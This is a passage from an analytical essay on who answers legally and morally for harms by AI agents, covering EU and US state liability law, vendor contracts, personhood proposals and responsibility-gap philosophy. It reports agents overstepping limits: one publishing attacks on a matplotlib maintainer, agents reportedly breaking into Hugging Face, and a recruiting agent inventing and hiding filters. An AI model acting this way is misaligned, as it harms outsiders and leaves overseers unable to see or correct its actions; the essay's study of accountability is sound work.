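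The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped the engineer most. The European Commission published the proposal in 2022 to cover claims based on fault, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jozef Síkela, a commissioner, told the European Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

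The political groups in the same debate disagreed widely about what is missing. Socialists and Greens want a new liability act, but Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has taken a similar line on autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines punish a company without compensating its victims, who still have to prove fault and causation. Benifei is right, because a regulator could fine an employer millions over a badly supervised recruiting agent and the engineer would receive none of it.

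### American states close one escape route

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

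The section is narrow. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may blame each other. In the burst seal case, the vendor could not argue that the agent chose the part by itself. It could argue that nobody would have expected this mistake from a product that had bought thousands of parts correctly, which is nearly the same argument in terms of foreseeability. The neighbour would then describe the risk more broadly, as the risk that a purchasing agent will sometimes order the wrong part. The section does not settle which description a court should adopt.

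California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the break-in a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If section 1714.46 applies to the suit, OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but it can dispute that it should have expected the break-in.

Connecticut has a similar rule for discrimination cases, which removes a defense without creating a new kind of claim. Mills reports that it took effect on 1 October 2026 and that the state's human rights commission may, but need not, consider an employer's anti-bias testing.

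From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also tell applicants which tool they use, what it is for and what categories of data it uses. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* notes that the act gives individuals no right to sue. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, adds that only the attorney general can enforce the notice requirement. Shipman & Goodwin's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* explains that the attorney general may first give employers 60 days to correct violations that occur before 2028. An applicant who never received a notice can therefore complain to the state but cannot sue the employer over it.

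Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026. Mills describes the law as requiring developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but that was the central duty of the 2024 act and may not describe the replacement accurately. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if they didn't intend it. These state laws matter more because the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Private plaintiffs, including those in *Mobley v. Workday*, can still bring such cases.

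Singapore's framework holds deployers accountable for their agents. It is only guidance, but it may have some legal effect because a judge deciding whether a company was careless could look to it for what a careful deployer does.

### Contracts that send the risk back

Statutes and court rulings mostly decide who must pay the injured person. Contracts decide who bears the cost in the end.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 are typical of what developers offer. OpenAI did not warrant that its service would be accurate or uninterrupted, and it limited its total liability to what the customer had paid in the twelve months before the event that gave rise to the liability. It promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property. In return, customers promised to cover outsiders' claims, such as a rejected applicant's discrimination claim, that arose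 from the applications they built.

Vendors use much the same structure. Salesforce sells business agents under the name Agentforce. Its standard services agreement limits each side's liability to the fees paid for the service concerned in the previous twelve months, and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses. The customer must also defend Salesforce against claims arising from the customer's unlawful use of the service. Unlike large customers, small ones usually cannot negotiate better terms.

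A liability limit tied to fees doesn't vary with the size of the harm. Suppose the manufacturing company pays its vendor $30,000 a year, and a court makes the company pay the neighbour the whole $100,000. The vendor was 60% at fault, so the company should recover $60,000 from it, but the contract would probably limit that to $30,000. The company would then bear $70,000 of the loss despite being only 40% at fault. It could recover nothing for an ordinary purchasing error like the one that excluded Birch, because the vendor could call the missed saving an indirect loss.

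Under the EU's new directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person, but the companies involved can divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The directive also allows a manufacturer to waive its claim against a small software firm that supplied a defective component. This protects young companies but leaves the manufacturer with the loss.

Parties outside the contract can also shift risk to the user. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, ActuIA reports. This is arguably reasonable, because a bank that receives a valid password cannot tell the agent from the customer. The argument is weaker when an agent has its own identifier and a signed limit, because the bank can then check what the customer authorised.

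These terms divide the risk according to bargaining power, so the party with the most control over a fault may bear the smallest share of its cost. A buyer that cannot negotiate a higher limit could instead ask for concessions that are easier for the vendor to make, such as a copy of every trace, notice before a model changes, and help with answering complaints. These concessions would also make it easier to prove a claim against the vendor.

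### Proposals to change who answers

Some proposals would place liability on a party that can pay. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025) recommends changing the law to make service providers liable for harm caused by agents, because the providers are often best placed to compensate for it. It also recommends requiring codes for tracing correlated failures, a way to interrupt any agent, and disclosure of source code after faulty behaviour.

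This would make claims much simpler, because the neighbour could sue the vendor without first finding out who misread the unit. The vendor could insure itself and spread the cost over its prices. But a provider would also pay for settings it did not choose. The manufacturing company would have less reason to check an agent's purchases of safety-critical parts if it bore none of the risk. A right to recover part of the money from a careless deployer would restore that reason, unless the contract removed the right. Source code would explain little about a language model, whose behaviour depends on its training and on what it reads during a run.

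A 2026 proposal from Harvard would assign liability in proportion to each party's control over the agent. This is appealing because control is one of the things that make judgement fair. In the example, the vendor controlled how the agent handled units and the company let it buy without a check, so both would pay something. But companies can word their contracts to get around this kind of test. A vendor could add an approval button and say that the customer now controls the agent, and a court would have to check whether the button gave the customer any real control.

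A more radical idea is to give AI systems a legal status of their own. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A society could subject an agent to sanctions, or let it make contracts, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. All four writers work at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems.

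Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it does harm, a claimant has nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. Maritime law lets a court arrest a vessel and sell it to satisfy a claim, because ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software.

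The comparison works only as far as the agent has something to seize. Unlike a ship, which is valuable and exists in one place, a copy of an agent is worth almost nothing and can be restarted elsewhere under another name. Arresting the agent in the matplotlib incident would have stopped it from publishing, which has some value, but Scott Shambaugh would not have received any money. Compulsory insurance or a deposit could supply the funds, but somebody would have to pay for it and a registry would have to refuse agents without it. Registration would then already identify a responsible person, so there would be little need to sue the agent.

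Critics worry more that companies would use legal personality for agents to shield themselves from liability. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a form of electronic personality for advanced robots, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it the following year. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned of the same danger at about that time. A manufacturing company could assign its purchasing to an agent with $5,000 in its account and refer the neighbour to the agent for the rest. Courts can sometimes hold owners liable when they have set up a company in this way, but this is slow and expensive for claimants. For recruiting and purchasing agents, which have an identifiable deployer, legal personality would add a defendant with less money than the existing ones. The case for it is limited to agents that have no owner, and even there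 a duty to register may do more good.

### Where the law names nobody

Many failures that look like gaps in the law occur because the claimant cannot identify the responsible party, collect from it or prove the case. The operator of the matplotlib agent was probably liable for defamation, but was anonymous. A bankrupt vendor owes the neighbour money but cannot pay. The EU directive partly addresses this problem. If a manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer or the manufacturer's representative is liable too, and a distributor that cannot name any of them within a month can become liable itself. In many American states, a claimant can also hold a commercial seller strictly liable for a defective product, sometimes only if the manufacturer is insolvent or out of reach. But the claimant would first have to persuade the court that software is a product. Where the defendant is known and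 solvent, as in *Mobley*, the problem is usually a lack of evidence, which rules on disclosure and presumptions can partly remedy.

In other cases a claimant could have every record and still lose. If the twelve-month filter disadvantages all groups equally, the engineer has no discrimination claim in most American states, and an employer generally owes a stranger no duty to search for candidates carefully. Birch has no claim against a private buyer that misread a database, even though the error would be visible in the trace. Such losses went uncompensated long before agents existed, since a human recruiter or buyer could make the same mistake without being liable.

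Agents also widen a smaller gap in the law. Nobody has to pay under negligence or strict liability if every company took reasonable care, the harm was of a kind nobody could foresee, and it falls outside product liability. The employer might have to pay under vicarious liability if courts extended it to agents and judged the purchase or the rejection by the standard of a competent employee. The employer would then pay for its agent's careless acts as it does for its staff's, even if it could not have foreseen them.

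For the engineer and Birch, a right to reasons may be more realistic than a right to damages. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Losing bidders for EU public contracts already have a right to reasons, but neither right helps a person who never learns that a decision was made.

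## Whether autonomy itself makes accountability impossible

The law can make an employer pay for an outcome that nobody at the company could have foreseen, but owing money does not mean the employer deserves blame. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that once a machine is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does, regardless of the records, contracts and statutes in place.

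### Matthias's argument

The idea goes back to a computer programmer who became a philosopher. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by describing how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
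3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so no manual can describe its behaviour in advance.
4. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can then predict or control what the machine does in a particular case.
5. So nobody is fairly responsible for it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap.

Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th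 floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are part of how it works and do not indicate a defect.

Most AI agents don't learn in exactly this way, because their models' weights usually stay fixed while they work. But a stored note such as "prefers people currently employed" serves much the same purpose as the vehicle's stored images. A language model also lacks a manual in Matthias's sense from the start, since nobody can list everything it might do with an open-ended request. The third step therefore applies to agents at least as well as to lifts.

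The argument is weaker where it moves from the particular case to responsibility in general. Even if nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand this executive on this day, the building's manager could have predicted that a lift that experiments would sometimes keep people waiting, and could have asked for an override. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". It is the main point for the maintenance engineer, because the complaint is that somebody let an agent invent filters and hide them.

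Another footnote considers having a human expert check the machine's decisions. Matthias dismisses this, arguing that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. That is true of his example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. It is much less true of recruiting, where a person can check the criteria for a search in a minute and still save days of searching.

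Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together and concludes that the manufacturer cannot be liable either. The EU has since extended strict product liability to software, so any gap that remains for the harms those rules cover is moral.

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several problems. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, each of which can fail for its own reasons. The examples in this table come from cases discussed earlier.

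| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame, because everyone has a legitimate excuse | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented a harmful combination of two agent skills |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision to those it affects | A bank employee cannot tell a customer why the system refused a loan |
| Public accountability | A public official who can explain a decision to a public forum | Veterans Affairs staff cannot see who made the final decision to end a contract |
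| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to act on it | A vendor's engineers regard career breaks as the customer's concern |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn. AI makes such gaps more common by making decisions more opaque and involving more contributors. They trace the gap in public accountability partly to governments that hand discretion to technical experts, often at private companies whose work the public cannot easily examine. A government could hand over discretion this way even with a simple program, and could stop without changing the program. The gap in active responsibility depends heavily on what engineers and managers learn to care about.

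This makes it hard to defend the general claim that autonomy destroys responsibility. Autonomy most directly affects culpability, while opacity affects moral accountability. An employer might be unable to explain why a model gave the engineer a low score but could still explain to a tribunal why it relied on the score.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "fatalism", the view that the gap is new and intractable. They also reject "deflationism", the view that it is a false problem, and "solutionism", the idea that one technical or legal tool will fix it. They recommend designing the whole arrangement of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to relevant human reasons and fits people's abilities. In the 2021 paper, this is more a direction for design than a worked-out method.

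A later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is useful because a recruiter who cannot see a filter needs a different remedy from one who can see it but is not allowed to remove it.

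### Replies that find no troubling gap

Other philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes two ways they do so. Some say no responsibility needs assigning. Others say ordinary methods, such as tracing an error back to whoever supervised the system, already assign it to the right person.

According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap once the concepts are clear. Peter Königs asked in 2022 whether such gaps are a problem even if they exist. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) summarise this position as the view that existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. People already use insurance or taxes to share the cost of harms that are nobody's fault, such as storm damage.

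This reply works better for some harms than for others. A neighbour whose house fills with oil may need money more than somebody to blame. The maintenance engineer, however, has no claim for compensation in most places, so existing institutions have little to handle. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. This objection would hold even if the victims received full compensation.

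Whether a gap seems troubling also depends on older disagreements about blame. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate depends on how important "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, are. People who think resentment needs a proper target will be disturbed when there isn't one, while those who see responsibility mainly as a way to improve future conduct will ask instead who can change the agent's settings.

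Other replies hold that whoever decides to use the machine is responsible. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an argument that people are responsible for choosing to deploy a system they neither understand nor control. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, develops a similar view with an imaginary factory where a person presses a button and robots build a car. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to work without it. Nobody asked for the new design, but the factory would have done nothing if the person hadn't pressed the button, and anyone who starts an adaptable system can expect it to make mistakes. Calderonio therefore holds that people still exercise control by starting the system.

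This argument shows that some person always had a choice. It is less convincing about what that person could foresee, because "the system may make mistakes" covers almost anything that could go wrong. It may also place responsibility on the wrong person. In the engineer's case, the recruiter pressed the button, but the vendor and the employer had decided that the recruiter would not see the filters. A rule that blames whoever pressed the button could easily create a moral crumple zone.

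People can also take on responsibility voluntarily. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilisation" in discussing tragic choices, and the healthcare paper extends the idea to a radiologist who defers to a system that nobody can fully explain. A head of recruitment could promise, before an agent starts work, to answer for whatever it does. The promise would make it fairer to question that person later, provided they were free to refuse the role and had the power to stop the agent.

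### Does everything fall on the human?

Sarma (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Matthias, arguing in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a language model trained on human feedback can never be the kind of thing that norms govern, so the people around it must carry all the accountability.

On Sarma's account, an agent in the full sense must treat some boundaries as ones it cannot trade away, and must stop when it is about to cross one. Training on human feedback gives each answer a single score, which combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else the raters care about. If accuracy contributes 100 points, a system that maximises the score will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. Extra penalties only change how many points the system must gain elsewhere before it crosses a boundary.

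The inference from training to behaviour is questionable, because a model that learned from a single score does not necessarily calculate one when it answers, and its learned habits may include stopping. The surrounding software can also block forbidden commands, whatever the model produces. Sarma regards this as managing a tool from outside, which does not make the tool an agent, but outside management is enough for accountability. If a recruiting agent cannot send a rejection without permission, for example, the employer does not need it to have a conscience.

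Sarma's account of what happens next fits the evidence on human approval better. Because the machine cannot bear responsibility, the system depends on people with enough time to judge its output. Managers who see work moving quickly raise quotas, and reviewers start checking whether an output looks right instead of whether it is right. Sarma writes that accountability then becomes "structurally impossible", but that redesigning the institution can restore the reviewers' judgement.

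The first of these statements is too strong, even on Sarma's own terms. The managers who set the quotas are also people, and a forum can still question them after reviewers have been turned into box-checkers. Accountability becomes impossible only where the reviewer is the only person who answers for the decision.

### The Accountability Horizon

None of these philosophical arguments specifies a level of autonomy at which accountability should fail. Tibebu and Shemtaga propose one in a theorem about groups in which people and AI agents influence each other.

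The theorem concerns feedback loops. Suppose a search agent finds candidates, a ranking agent scores them, and a recruiter accepts some and rejects others. The search agent then adjusts its criteria to the recruiter's choices, and the process repeats. Each of the loop's three members responds to something another has done.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy with two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is roughly how often the agent acts outside the range of actions that its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. They multiply the two:

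compound autonomy = executive autonomy × epistemic autonomy

If both numbers are 0.9, compound autonomy is 0.81. When the agents in a loop differ, the theorem uses the lowest value among them.

It then asks whether one can divide responsibility for an outcome into shares while respecting four rules, or axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who made a causal difference to the outcome get a share.
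- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given to this type of outcome, knowing what they knew and acting as they did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

The proof is short. Take a type of outcome that depends only on how the members of the loop respond to each other. By attributability, everybody outside the loop gets nothing. Each member's ability to foresee the outcome depends on predicting at least one autonomous agent, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that this limits the member's foresight to 1 minus the compound autonomy. By foreseeability, the same limit applies to each share. With n members, the shares can therefore add up to at most

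n × (1 − compound autonomy).

Completeness requires a total of 1, so no division can satisfy the rules if the maximum is below 1. This happens whenever compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, the threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity.

For the hiring loop, n is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67.

| Hiring arrangement | Limit for each member | Limit for all three together | What the theorem implies |
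|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, compound autonomy 0.81 | 0.19 | 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 | At least 0.43 stays unassigned |
| Loop, compound autonomy 0.45 | 0.55 | 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 | It no longer rules out a full division |
| The agents produce one shortlist and do not react to the recruiter | None from the theorem | None from the theorem | It does not apply |

### Testing the theorem

The answer depends on whether the rules describe responsibility well, and the foreseeability rule does not. It limits a person's share of responsibility for an outcome to the probability they could foresee. Strict liability and vicarious liability conflict with this rule, because they can make a company answer for outcomes that nobody there could foresee. The rule also fits moral blame poorly, even when no machine is involved, because foresight seems to be a condition for blame rather than a limit on its amount. If a drunk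 driver has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing somebody and does kill somebody, the rule would limit the driver's share of the responsibility to 1%, but most people would say that knowingly taking the risk makes the driver fully to blame.

The proof also has a problem. The appendix limits a member's foresight to the general frequency of the outcome plus whatever the member can learn about the current run, but the final limit leaves out the frequency. Suppose that loops of this kind exclude people with career breaks 60% of the time, and that the recruiter knows this. The recruiter can then give the outcome a probability of 0.6 without any idea of what the agents will do today, which is far above the supposed limit of 0.19. If the other members could use the same figure, the limits would add up to 1.8 and the impossibility result would no longer hold. At most, the theorem covers outcomes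 that are both rare and hard to predict, and an employer that has tested its agents will know about the common ones.

The exclusion of outsiders is just as important. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that outsiders have no effect by holding fixed the rules that the loop's members follow. But the employer helped set those rules when it chose how much autonomy the agents would have, as did the vendor when it decided what they would show the recruiter. The calculation can still place both companies outside the loop and assign them no share, although they have the most power to prevent the outcome. If the employer counted as a fourth party and could have given this type of outcome a probability of 0.43 or more, its share could cover everything that the other three leave unassigned.

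A full division of responsibility also doesn't ensure that people can answer for all of it, because software may receive shares. With compound autonomy at 0.45, the recruiter can bear at most 0.55, so the two agents must take at least 0.45 between them. Nobody can answer for the agents' share, because an agent cannot explain itself to a forum or bear consequences. If only people could receive shares, a lone recruiter could take full responsibility only when compound autonomy was zero. Keeping compound autonomy below the 0.67 threshold therefore doesn't guarantee human accountability.

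Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof also fails to establish their claim that a full division of responsibility is always possible below the threshold. The proof divides responsibility in proportion to foresight and assumes that the members' foresight values add up to at least 1, which is often false for rare harms. If all three members of the hiring loop see a 10% chance that it will reject the best candidate, their values add up to 0.3, and the rules prevent a full division even with very little autonomy. The rules would also prevent a full division among a committee of three people with the same foresight, so the obstacle comes from the rules rather than the machines.

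The formula's threshold rises from 0.67 for three members to 0.9 for ten, because each new member brings another allowance of responsibility. This is odd, since anyone who has tried to find out who made a decision in a large organisation would expect accountability to get harder as a group grows. At a compound autonomy of 0.7, the hiring loop fails the test because 3 × 0.3 is 0.9, which is less than 1. If the employer routes the results through one more agent with the same autonomy, the limit becomes 1.2 and the test no longer rules out accountability.

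Tibebu and Shemtaga write that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility while autonomy stays above the threshold. For transparency, this follows from their definitions, because making an agent easier to understand lowers its epistemic autonomy. Suppose the employer makes the two agents show the recruiter their criteria and the data behind them, and epistemic autonomy falls from 0.9 to 0.5. With executive autonomy still at 0.9, compound autonomy drops to 0.45. The loop is now below the threshold, although the agents have the same permissions and only the information shown to the recruiter has changed.

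The experiments add little. A program generated 3,000 random groups of people and agents and found an accountability shortfall in exactly the cases the theorem predicts, but this was guaranteed because it calculated the shortfall with the theorem's own formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the tests check internal consistency, not whether the model fits real deployments. Their three worked examples also use assumed values, and none starts above the threshold of 0.667. A hospital scores 0.175, a trading firm scores 0.621, and an office of elected officials has no feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga had to raise the trading agents' autonomy to 0.700 to produce a failure.

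They conclude that accountability is possible at any level of autonomy when there is no feedback loop between people and agents. The engineer's case suggests otherwise. The agent made one search, added a hidden filter and sent the invitations, without adjusting to anything the recruiter did. The recruiter still could not have answered for the filter. Feedback makes prediction harder, but it is only one reason people lose track of what an agent is doing.

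The theorem does expose a weakness in dividing responsibility among individuals when each depends on what the others will do. Tibebu and Shemtaga propose assigning responsibility to groups instead, and find that the impossibility disappears if the attributability rule requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Forums have long done something similar by holding a company answerable as a body.

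### Gaps in committees without AI

A result in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) suggests how common such gaps are among people. Naumov and Tao call a person responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure has a gap if it can produce an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

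Suppose three managers vote secretly on whether to interview the engineer, and the majority decides. All three vote no. None of them could have guaranteed an interview, because the other two could have outvoted them. So nobody is individually responsible, even though three people freely made the decision and no computer was involved.

Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows the state of the process, a procedure for yes-or-no decisions is free of responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however events unfold, one person can at some point settle the matter either way, though it need not be the same person each time. Their example is a university dean who can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee. The committee members escape individual responsibility, but the dean does not, because the dean could have chosen either answer before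 passing the question on.

Most committees, juries and parliaments are not elected dictatorships, so they have gaps on this definition. Such gaps may be normal, and societies may manage them by holding the committee or its institution answerable. Or the definition may be too demanding, since three managers who vote down a good candidate for a bad reason each seem to deserve some blame. Either way, finding a gap does not show that autonomous machines caused it.

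Handing a decision to an agent does not necessarily create a gap either. A head of recruitment who could personally accept or reject an applicant, but lets an agent decide, is in the same position as the dean. The definition overstates what this person could do in practice, though, because nobody can personally decide thousands of applications.

When people do not know everything that has happened, an elected dictatorship in the ordinary sense no longer guarantees that somebody is responsible. In such cases, Naumov and Tao count someone as responsible only if they knew which action would have prevented the outcome. In their example of drawing straws, Bob could avoid the short straw by picking the other one, but it would be wrong to blame him for not knowing which it was. A recruiter who could have demanded an interview for the engineer, but did not know the filter existed, is in a similar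 position.

The theorem also covers only decisions with two possible outcomes. If the managers could accept, reject or waitlist the engineer, some procedures without a dictator would have no gaps.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for somebody responsible for the gap itself. Suppose two managers review an application in turn, either can reject it, and the first does. The second can no longer change the outcome, and the first could not have guaranteed an interview, because the second might have said no. Neither is responsible in the original sense. But the first manager could have made sure somebody would be responsible by leaving the decision to the second. Jiang and Naumov call this "second-order" responsibility.

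They prove that if a fixed number of parties each act once, in turn, knowing the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at some level for a bad outcome. Their informal example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible for the missing review. If the chair assigned nobody, no reviewer is responsible for it, and the chair is responsible for creating that gap.

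AI agents often act repeatedly and out of sight, so the theorem does not apply directly to them, but the idea still fits hiring well. An employer that lets an agent reject applicants without anyone seeing the reason may be unable to name a person who wrongly rejected the engineer. It can usually name the person who approved that arrangement, and it is fair to ask that person why nobody could answer for the rejection.

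### Twenty conditions and "regardless of effort"

Nguyen and colleagues base their argument on literature and interviews instead of mathematics. They use the term "constitutive AI unaccountability" for an arrangement of people, systems and institutions in which nobody could take the role of answering to a forum. Of their 27 interviewees, 13 had technical backgrounds, 7 had legal backgrounds, and 7 study or manage the social side of AI. The interviews were part of a broader project on accountability, so the questions did not specifically address the 20 conditions.

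Nguyen and colleagues label each condition structural, technological, normative or a mixture. Structural conditions concern roles, laws and organisations, and normative ones concern beliefs and how people talk about responsibility.

| Origin | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 5 | Opaque systems; outcomes that nobody can trace; systems without moral capacities; speed or scale beyond human oversight; oversight that decays over time |
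| Technology and institutions | 1 | Chains of models or agents that keep growing |
| Institutions | 8 | Many hands within one organisation; many hands across several; market power; no legal personhood; no natural personhood; a flat belief that nobody can sanction the system; unclear law; responsibility without authority |
| Institutions and norms | 2 | Ignorance of existing standards; putting profit first |
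| Norms | 4 | Shifting blame; deferring to the machine; treating the machine as a person; claims that AI is too complex to govern |

By Nguyen and colleagues' classification, 14 of the 20 conditions do not come from the technology. Some of the six that do also depend partly on institutions. Oversight decays partly because developers leave and standards fall behind. Some outcomes are untraceable because nobody kept the records. An agent works too fast for human oversight only if someone lets it act without waiting. Nguyen and colleagues also report that commercial secrecy contributes to opacity, since companies have reasons to keep their systems hard to examine.

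The lack of moral capacities is inherent to the technology, and the two kinds of personhood concern the same issue. But all three conditions also apply to a spreadsheet, and courts can still question the company that used it.

Nguyen and colleagues tried out the framework by turning the conditions into 20 questions and applying them to OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. They detected 17 of the conditions, but not deference to the machine, claims that the system is too complex to govern, or putting profit first. Any of those three might still be present, because they relied on the project's documentation, an account of the incident and a security analysis.

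The number is less alarming than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw as the most autonomous agent with public documentation, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the count. Several of their findings would also apply to much ordinary open-source software, such as its having hundreds of contributors but no single owner, and a licence that disclaims liability.

"Regardless of effort" refers to effort within an unchanged arrangement, so some measures that most people would call effort do not count against the claim. Examples include naming a responsible person inside a company and setting penalties that exceed the gains from ignoring the rules, both of which Nguyen and colleagues treat as changes to the arrangement.

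In that sense, the claim is true but modest. It would be a mistake to tell the engineer that accountability was impossible, because the employer could have made it possible by choosing a different setting.

The phrase is more informative about arrangements that are hard to change. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that some companies benefit when nobody can hold them to account, and that dominant companies can set the terms on which everyone else uses their systems. A small employer may have no realistic way to obtain a vendor's records, even though the vendor could release them at any time. Matthias has also come to stress the power of companies, saying in a 2023 Irish Times article that closing the gap would require confronting the big technology firms and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".
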